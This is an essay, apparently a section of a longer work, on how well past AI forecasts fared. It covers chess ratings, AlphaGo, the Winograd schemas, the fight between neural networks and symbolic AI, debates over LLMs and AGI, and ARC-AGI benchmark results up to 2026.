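Little of this helped with other problems. The features were specific to chess, and tree search works best when a problem has exact rules, a complete list of legal moves and a clear result. In his 1957 speech, Simon gave the example of an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. The executive cannot list every possible policy and has no formula for scoring them. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky concluded that people had mostly learned from Deep Blue's victory that chess was easier than they thought, and had learned much less about progress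 towards AGI.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that nobody believed chess was essential to building an intelligent agent, because most people play it badly and are no less intelligent for it. This may describe opinion by 1997, but it contradicts what Feigenbaum and McCorduck remembered of the 1950s. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about what success at chess would show as they learned how programs came to play it.

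### Would chess ratings have given the date?

Chess has a rating scale that applies to both people and programs. On this scale, called Elo, a player who is 200 points stronger than an opponent should score about 76% against them. The first program to play in human tournaments, Mac Hack, had a rating of roughly 1,500 in 1967, and Kasparov's was close to 2,800 in 1997. The table shows when a straight line from 1967 through a later program's rating would have reached 2,800:

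| Later program | Average gain since 1967 | Year the line reaches 2,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.6: about 2,000 in 1977 | 50 points a year | 1993 |
| Belle: about 2,250 in 1983 | 47 points a year | 1995 |
| Deep Thought: about 2,550 in 1988 | 50 points a year | 1993 |

These dates are too early by at most four years. The programs had American ratings, which tended to run higher than the international ratings used for Kasparov, and correcting for this would bring the dates closer to 1997. The calculation benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in 1977 could not be sure that the trend would stay linear. But in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Ray Kurzweil made a similar extrapolation and expected computers to beat the best human players by 2000.

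Experts who relied on judgement did worse, and they erred in both directions. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1988 Kasparov made the opposite mistake when he dismissed the idea that a computer could beat a grandmaster in tournament play before 2000. That November, Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

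*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* calls extrapolating a trend without knowing its causes a "non-causal" model. For chess, forecasters knew much of the cause as well as the trend. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two creators, played versions of the program against each other that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Each extra move of depth, counting the two sides' moves separately, added roughly 200 rating points. If the shortcut described above is used well, an extra move takes about six times as much computation, or a little over two and a half doublings. If computing speed doubled every eighteen months to two years, ratings should have risen by 40 to 50 points a year, which is about what happened.

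From the late 1970s, chess met the conditions for forecasting fairly exactly when the goal would be reached. The goal was clear, ratings measured progress, and a known method needed only faster machines and steady engineering. Simon could not have made the same calculation in 1957 because he had neither the ratings nor the method.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. After Deep Blue's victory, Go replaced chess as the game that people expected to require real intelligence. A typical position allows about 250 moves. Since all the stones are alike, counting them is a poor way to judge who is winning, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function by hand.

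In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, or even longer. George Johnson, who wrote the article, thought a program would have to recognise subtle patterns and draw on something like human intuition. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief designer of Deep Blue's chips, disagreed in a 2007 article for *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that engineers could build a world-champion Go machine within ten years, using essentially the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was one of the strongest, when a machine would beat a top professional without a head start. He said he disliked making predictions, but guessed ten years.

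It took less than two years. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Lee had seen the games against Fan Hui and expected to lose at most one game.

Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method, since AlphaGo did not win by brute force. Johnson was closer about the method, because AlphaGo relied on learned pattern recognition, but Hut's estimate of a hundred years, in the same article, was five times too long. People can evidently be right about when a problem will be solved and wrong about how, or the other way round.

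### How networks guided AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2016, had two main neural networks. The policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between people, and it then predicted the player's move correctly 57% of the time. An improved version of this network played against itself, and DeepMind used positions from those games to train the value network, which estimated the chance of winning from a given position and so served as the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write.

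AlphaGo chose a move by running many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step in a line, it followed the move with the highest total of

average result so far + bonus,

where the bonus was proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*). *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search had already tried it. Moves that looked natural to the network therefore received attention first, but the bonus shrank with each visit, so a natural-looking move that led to bad results soon lost its place. When a line reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played out to the end. It added this score to the averages for all the moves on the line, and finally played the move it had visited most.

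With this guidance, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. This selective search was closer to what Simon and Newell had expected, although AlphaGo learned which moves to consider through training rather than from rules written by programmers. The method also extended to other games. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used a similar combination of search and self-play to learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games, though it still needed exact rules and a clear winner.

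### What the trend in Go showed

The gap between Go programs and professionals was measurable in handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game begins. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with nine stones, and in March 2012 another program, Zen, did so with four. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected an even game by early 2015. But Crazy Stone still needed four stones to beat professionals in March 2013 and March 2014. The average gain from 2008 to 2014 was 0.9 stones a year, which would have led to an even game in 2018 if it had continued, but there was no gain in the last two of those years.

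These were single games against different professionals, so any date based on them is rough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used amateur ranks instead. He noted that programs had been rising by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. The trend was good evidence that a win wouldn't take a hundred years, but it gave no reason to think 2016 was more likely than 2020.

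Research on the method gave a better warning. In December 2014, seven months after Coulom's guess, Chris Maddison and colleagues, including several at DeepMind, reported that a neural network could predict strong players' moves 55% of the time. The network supplied much of what Go programs had lacked, and without looking ahead it beat GNU Go, a conventional program, in 97% of games.

Go programs improved abruptly when DeepMind combined such networks with search. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it beat Crazy Stone in 77% of games even after giving it four free stones, about the same head start that Crazy Stone had needed against professionals. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily as programmers improved one method for decades, but the method changed in Go, and extrapolating from the old method's results gave too late a date.

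### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of language understanding based on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". Only the verb changes, so readers must be using the difference between the two verbs.

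Levesque and his colleagues thought this required common sense. A reader needs to know that someone might refuse a permit because they fear violence or because the applicant advocates it. Other pairs required knowledge of the sizes of objects, what people can see past a pillar, or how people feel about someone who paid for their education. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of Levesque's early collaborators on the challenge, explain how its designers tried to rule out shortcuts. The designers excluded a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. They also excluded one about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in text.

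The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the nearer noun would be right for one version and wrong for the other, so it would score 50% on average, the same as guessing. People scored between 92% and 96% in most studies. Levesque expected the test to be easier to mark and harder to cheat than a conversation with a machine.

The Winograd schema challenge's designers expected a successful program to contain common-sense knowledge and reason with it. Some early programs tried this by extracting facts from a sentence, finding background knowledge and applying logic. One solved 84% of the problems when researchers prepared the input and the knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the input. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. Most of the others, which largely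 relied on hand-coded knowledge, did no better than chance.

### The two-year forecast

When Yudkowsky asked the panel of AI researchers what nobody would achieve within two years, one panellist named the Winograd schemas. Yudkowsky quotes the panellist as "quite confident" that scores, then 50% to 60%, would not reach "80, 90%" in that time, "regardless of the techniques people use".

Yudkowsky does not name the conference, but he says DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was there. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Hassabis on a panel about human-level AI on 7 January 2017, which was probably the occasion. If so, the forecast period ended in January 2019.

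The highest score at that point on the full standard set of 273 problems was 63.7%, reported the previous June in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018). *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1% as the first score better than chance in 2018, which understates programs' progress by then. By either figure, the panellist was right by more than 16 percentage points.

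Programs passed the threshold soon afterwards. In June 2019 one scored 89.0% on a version of the challenge with a different set of sentences, and that November another scored 90.1% on the standard set. The forecast therefore held for the two years the panellist named, but would have failed if he had said three. Even if the conference has been misidentified, the forecast was right on the standard set, because Yudkowsky's essay appeared in October 2017, more than two years before the 90.1% score. On the other set, it would have been wrong if the panel took place in June 2017 or later.

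Yudkowsky thought the panellist might already be nervous, because a paper submitted within weeks of the conference had reported a score of 70%. He probably meant a 2017 result. Kocijan and colleagues list it at 70% but mark it as coming from a modified version of the test, which usually meant a hand-picked subset. Another system from the same team scored only 52.8% on the full set. Comparing scores over time therefore requires checking that they cover the same problems.

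Linear extrapolation would again have given a rough date. The record on the full set of Winograd schemas rose by 11 percentage points between 2017 and June 2018, and at that rate it would have reached 90% in late 2020. It reached 90% about a year earlier than that, because researchers had started using much larger language models.

### How language models passed the test

Trinh and Le gave their program no list of facts and no rules of logic. They trained neural networks to predict words in large amounts of ordinary text. To find out what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the program replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and compared

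P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")

with the same probability after "the suitcase". It chose the noun that made the rest of the sentence more likely. Averaging 14 such networks gave the 63.7%. The system that scored 90.1% used a larger network, which its developers had first trained on general text and then on thousands of similar problems written by paid online workers.

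Most people who worked on the challenge had expected a different result. *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (October 2018), a reply to Trinh and Le, argued that methods based on data could not be serious models of the common-sense reasoning needed to understand language. Thirteen months later, such a method scored above 90% on the challenge. The argument would have been wrong as a forecast about the test, but it was about reasoning, so a high score refutes it only if passing the test requires reasoning.

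### Passing a test and solving a problem

Kocijan and colleagues accept that AI has largely overcome the challenge as Levesque formulated it, but deny that this solved the problem of common sense. They think the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed to measure common-sense reasoning. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to as well.

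Simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 Winograd schema problems, despite precautions against this. In one example, a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" must be repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees. Models' scores fell considerably when researchers corrected for such flaws, for lenient scoring and for knowledge picked up from training data. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice. The problems also left out large areas of common sense, and only one pair was about what people know of each other's beliefs.

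This evidence is about systems from 2022 and earlier. Later language models explain such sentences far better, so the evidence does not show what those models lack. The criticism of the test still holds, because a system could score 90% with either broad common sense or a good store of word patterns.

Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was compiling the sentences, that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. Two months later another researcher, Ed Hovy, said a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to score well above chance. Neither critic gave a date, but both were more accurate than the test's designers about what a high score would mean.

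If solving a problem is enough to pass the test for it, the test will be passed by the time the problem is solved, but someone may find a shortcut and pass it much earlier. People who forecast when a test will be passed by judging how hard the whole problem is will therefore tend to give too late a date. That may have happened with Go, if people like Hut thought that a winning program would need most of human intelligence. People who extrapolate test scores to forecast when AI will have common sense will tend to give too early a date.

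Passing a test is weaker evidence of common sense when a system is more likely to pass by a shortcut. Suppose someone gives a new system a 10% chance of having broad common sense, and a system with common sense would pass the test 95% of the time. If a system without it would pass only 2% of the time, a pass raises the probability of common sense from 10% to 84%. If a system without it would pass half the time, a pass raises the probability only to 17%. In 2011 the designers of the Winograd schemas reasoned as if a system without common sense would pass 2% of the time, but by 2019 half the time was more realistic.

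Yudkowsky adds that people misjudge how hard different tasks are for machines, and that the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. One early success is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. The evidence is stronger if a single system passes many different tests that its developers did not prepare it for.

A harder test does not necessarily close the gap between test scores and common sense. In 2019 researchers made a much larger set of pronoun problems, WinoGrande, and used software to filter out those solvable by word association. Systems scored 79% on it that year and over 91% by 2021, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common sense over that period. They suggest tasks with less rigid answers, such as answering open questions about a long document in the system's own words. These would be harder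 to pass with a trick, but also harder to mark. Designers of more recent benchmarks, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles and the FrontierMath problems, have faced a similar trade-off.

Forecasters can avoid some of the confusion by giving two probabilities. In 2017 a researcher could have given a 40% chance that a system would score 90% on the Winograd schemas by 2020 and, if one did, a 20% chance that it would also choose the right explanation for nine out of ten of its answers. The second figure would have recorded in advance how much the researcher thought a high score would prove.

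## Neural networks and their rivals

Deep Blue won at chess with an evaluation function that engineers wrote by hand, while the programs that passed the Winograd test had learned from text. The two successes came from rival research traditions, symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic programs reason with rules that people write. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of each connection, called its weight, until the network gives the right answers to a set of examples. Someone has to write down the difference between cats and dogs for a symbolic program to tell them apart, whereas a neural network needs thousands of labelled photographs.

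Most AI researchers backed the symbolic tradition for decades, but neural networks now dominate the field. Some people predicted this, though whether they had good reasons is less clear.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded him, showed reporters an early neural network called the perceptron, simulated on an IBM computer. After about 50 attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. Neural networks now do both, but the 1958 demonstration was little evidence that they would.

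A perceptron with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, multiplies each by a weight and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*.

Otherwise it outputs 0. After each wrong answer, the training procedure shifts the weights and threshold slightly in the direction that would have helped. Rosenblatt proved that if any settings give the right answer to every example, this procedure will find some that do.

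In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert examined which tasks have such settings. The best-known task without any is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Each of the four cases puts a condition on the weights:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Right output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
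| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ exceeds *θ*. This contradicts the last condition, so training cannot find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

Minsky and Papert also proved theorems about more powerful perceptrons, which first extract fixed features from a picture and then compute a weighted sum of them. For example, they proved that such a perceptron can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one of its feature detectors looks at every dot. XOR is the same task with two dots.

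A second layer of units removes the difficulty with XOR. One hidden unit outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is on. Another outputs 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, which means both are on. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks with enough layers could compute any logical function. But they lacked a good way to train the hidden units, because training examples show only what the final output should be.

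Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension" to networks with several layers "is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. They honestly labelled this as a forecast, not a proof, but it appeared in a book of theorems and many readers gave it the same authority. In a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing" as a result of Minsky and Papert's book. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that researchers had already begun to leave the field because they could not train networks with several layers. If so, the book confirmed a decline that was under way.

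### Dreyfus and Shannon

Symbolic AI had its own critics. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early successes with games and logic puzzles would not extend to ordinary intelligence. A good chess player notices that part of the board looks weak before working through any moves, and a listener ignores most meanings of a word without considering them. A program would need rules for what to ignore, and more rules for when to apply them.

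Muehlhauser had suspected from other people's accounts that Dreyfus's report was poor. When he read it, he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded at the time, and those who did often misrepresented Dreyfus. But Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with symbolic methods. Read literally, these claims were wrong, because neural networks run on digital computers.

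He also did not know what would work instead. In 1988, when neural networks had become popular again, he and his brother Stuart wrote that the networks might simply be getting their deserved chance to fail, as symbolic AI had. A critic can have good evidence that one approach will stall without having evidence about which will succeed.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer to predicting the success of neural networks. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer. Groups of components would perform each function together, and no single component would have a simple, describable job. He thought such a machine would be very hard to invent. His description fits modern neural networks well, although engineers simulate them on conventional chips.

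Two years later Shannon also gave rough dates. He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming, Simon and Newell's approach, within ten or twenty years. He thought research on simulated nerve cells had a long-range future, but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. The largest simulated networks had a few thousand cells, and he estimated that the brain had ten billion. His forecast for neural networks held up well, except that the eventual breakthrough was in mathematics and computing.

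### Expert systems and backpropagation

In the 1980s symbolic AI became a business. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into "if–then" rules for programs called expert systems. One of these, R1, selected the parts needed for customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig, as quoted by Muehlhauser, say the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. A funder who judged the traditions by their practical results would then have chosen symbolic AI.

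The market collapsed soon afterwards. Expert systems did not learn, they failed outside their narrow subjects, and large sets of rules were expensive to maintain. Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank had warned in 1984 that the systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

Meanwhile, in 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train hidden units in *Nature*. The method, backpropagation, had several earlier inventors, but they had attracted little notice. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect and gives no clue about which way to move it. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly. Suppose an input *x* passes through a weight *w* to a hidden unit with output *h*, and then through a weight *v* to a final unit with output *y*. If the correct output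 is *t* and the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)², then for the standard S-shaped unit

∂*E*/∂*w* = (*y* − *t*) · *y*(1 − *y*) · *v* · *h*(1 − *h*) · *x*.

The first factor is how wrong the answer was. The others measure how strongly a small change in *w* affects the answer through the hidden unit and the final one. The training procedure then moves *w* a little in the direction that reduces the error. In a deeper network, the same multiplication continues backwards through every layer. Rumelhart and his colleagues used the method to train a small network to compute XOR.

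Minsky and Papert's conjecture now looked doubtful, but nobody had refuted it. Backpropagation was not guaranteed to find good weights, and in the 1988 edition of their book Minsky and Papert doubted that its success on small problems would carry over to large ones. In *Deep learning* (2015), Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton recall that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s, commonly thinking that training would get stuck at a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that any small change makes worse. This rarely turned out to be a serious problem in large networks. By the late 1990s, a system that LeCun had helped to build was already reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States.

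In March 1995, Vladimir Vapnik and Larry Jackel of Bell Labs made two bets about neural networks, with LeCun as a witness. Vapnik, who had developed a rival method called the support vector machine, bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet that by March 2000 there would be a quantitative explanation of why large networks trained on large databases work as well as they do. Both men lost, and each owed the other a dinner. Jackel had backed the method that would succeed, but he was wrong to expect that researchers would soon understand why it worked.

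### Could the doubters have been right?

*What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) quotes an essay in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that many researchers were sure backpropagation had no future. He says they were wrong, "but it would not have been surprising if they had been right", because everyone knew the brain does not learn by backpropagation. This is weak evidence, since a method can work without copying nature, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A stronger reason for his conclusion is that in 1990 nobody had the computers or the data to train a large network and check whether it would get stuck.

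Some researchers did say what neural networks were missing, which made their forecast better than a hunch. In the same collection, the physicist Seth Lloyd remembers that early networks were bad at telling a handwritten 7 from a 5. Researchers told him in the 1980s that the networks would succeed with much larger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands, and they were right.

But symbolic researchers said something similar. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which he estimated in 1986 would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years, but it still lacked an ordinary person's common sense. Researchers in both traditions would have told an outsider in 1986 that their methods only needed to be scaled up. Asking which techniques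 were new would not have helped either. Bart Kosko, another of the essayists, dismissed deep learning in 2015 as old algorithms on faster computers, much as Minsky and Schank had dismissed expert systems.

Better evidence came in 2011, when a neural network by Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland recognised German traffic signs more accurately than people did. The decisive result came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each. The winners' error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton reduced it to 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. If the error rate had kept falling at the previous year's pace, it would not have reached 15.3% until 2016. The network's developers trained its roughly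 60 million weights on 1.2 million images using two graphics chips.

Within a few years almost everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks. As with Go, results on related tasks had given real warning, but only a short time ahead.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton proposed a general rule for predicting which AI methods will succeed. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In his account, building in human knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and methods based on search or learning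 overtake those built on human knowledge.

In 1986, the rule would have favoured backpropagation over expert systems. It would also have favoured Deep Blue's enormous search over Simon and Newell's attempt to imitate grandmasters. But it would not have given a date in either case, and a funder who followed it in 1986 would have waited 26 years for the ImageNet result.

Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had used their knowledge of the problem to design vision networks that recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose and label the data. On this view, successful researchers moved human knowledge from one part of the system to another. Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as quickly as it had.

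Sutton's rule is also hard to apply because many methods can use more computing power, and the rule gives no way to predict how much each will improve. People who expect LLMs to lead to AGI often cite his essay, but Sutton called LLMs a dead end in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks they depend too much on text that people have written, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If Sutton and many admirers of his rule can draw opposite conclusions from it about the same technology, it is too vague to show which tradition will win.

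### Will language models lead to AGI?

Many others share Sutton's view. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by a panel on the future of the field, together with a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

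A random sample of AI researchers this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but these respondents chose to take part, and only a minority were researchers at companies, who know most about the largest systems. The question has bigger problems than the sample, because it gave no deadline and "unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach, and that was about to change, because companies had only just begun to sell language models trained to reason.

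An LLM generates text in small pieces called tokens, each based on those before it. LeCun, who has a definite alternative in mind, has argued that errors must therefore accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of leading the answer astray, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *e* at 0.1% and *n* at 5,000, this is less than 1%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often detect errors and go back, and they regularly solve problems with answers longer than 5,000 tokens.

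His argument from data is harder to dismiss. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by his estimate, has taken in some 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes. A large language model is trained on roughly the same amount of data as text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that AI systems will have to learn from sensory data as well as text. Critics reply that most visual data is redundant, and that children born blind still become intelligent.

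LeCun's proposed architecture, JEPA, learns from video with parts hidden. A model that generates video has to predict every missing pixel, including the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA instead converts the visible and hidden parts into abstract descriptions and learns to predict the hidden part's description from the visible part's, so it can ignore unpredictable details. A planner can then compare the predicted results of different actions and choose the one that comes closest to its goal. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. With it, robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories successfully picked up and placed objects 65% to 80% of the time. This result shows that his method can be useful, but not that LLMs lack a world model or cannot acquire one. LeCun left Meta later that year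 to found a company that develops models like V-JEPA 2.

Yann LeCun has made at least one testable forecast about what language models can learn from text. In a January 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object on a table that moves when someone pushes the table. He said that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

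Other sceptics list missing abilities, of which continual learning is probably the most important. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, and what it works out in one conversation is lost by the next unless someone saves it. It therefore doesn't get better at a job over six months as a new employee does. Retraining on new material can damage what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since the late 1980s. Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning would limit how useful AI is at work, and he gave even odds that by 2032 a system would learn on the job as easily as a person. Sceptics also list learning from few examples, forming long-range plans and performing reliably in unfamiliar situations.

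The case for continuing with neural networks rests partly on their record. Problems keep coming off lists of what they can't do, including the Winograd schemas and LeCun's table, often without the new paradigm that sceptics thought necessary. No rival approach has produced comparable results across so many tasks. Engineers may also be able to supply a missing ability from outside the network, for example by letting a model keep notes. However, the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the problems solved first are likely to be those that are easy to test. The approach with the better record can also be overtaken, as expert systems, which led in 1986, later were by neural networks.

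Even some of the people who made the present approach succeed now expect it to change. Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 network and later led research at OpenAI, said in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research.

### ARC-AGI as a test

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a benchmark to expose what he thought deep learning lacked. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. Each puzzle in his benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example "fill in each closed shape with the colour of its border", and the system must apply that rule to a new grid. Two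 people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report by the organisation that now runs the benchmark.

Chollet also predicted that a successful system would have to search for a short program that reproduces the examples, with a neural network suggesting which programs to try. When he helped launch a prize for solving the benchmark in June 2024, he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and said OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years by drawing attention and money away from other ideas. The scores at the time supported his view, since GPT-3 had scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, only about 5%.

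In December 2024 an early version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, or 87.5% with far more computation. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, puts the cost at $200 a puzzle for the lower score and over $1,000 for the higher one. OpenAI had also included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training data. But making a language model larger was not enough to come close to these scores. GPT-4.5, a very large model released two months later without training to reason at length, scored about 10%.

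Chollet immediately called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He also correctly forecast that it might score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark, which ordinary people would still find easy. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3% on it. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle without training.

Scores on the second version also rose quickly. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported a top score of 24% among 15,154 competition entries, which had to run on a small budget, and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

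ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach the goal without wasting moves. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. One experiment from that time fits the Bitter Lesson well. Using software that researchers had written by hand to help it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew about but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

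Scores had changed little by May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

| Version | When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% to 87.5% |
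| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

It took five years for a system to score around 85% on ARC-AGI-1, eleven months on ARC-AGI-2, and between five and six months on ARC-AGI-3 if the Provider Adapter score counts. Nobody could have predicted the September result by extrapolating the scores from March to May.

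### What the two scores for Astra mean

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all models alike and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

OpenAI had complained about the first arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness. The Decoder attributes that score to the loss of the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without companies' own settings makes the comparison fair.

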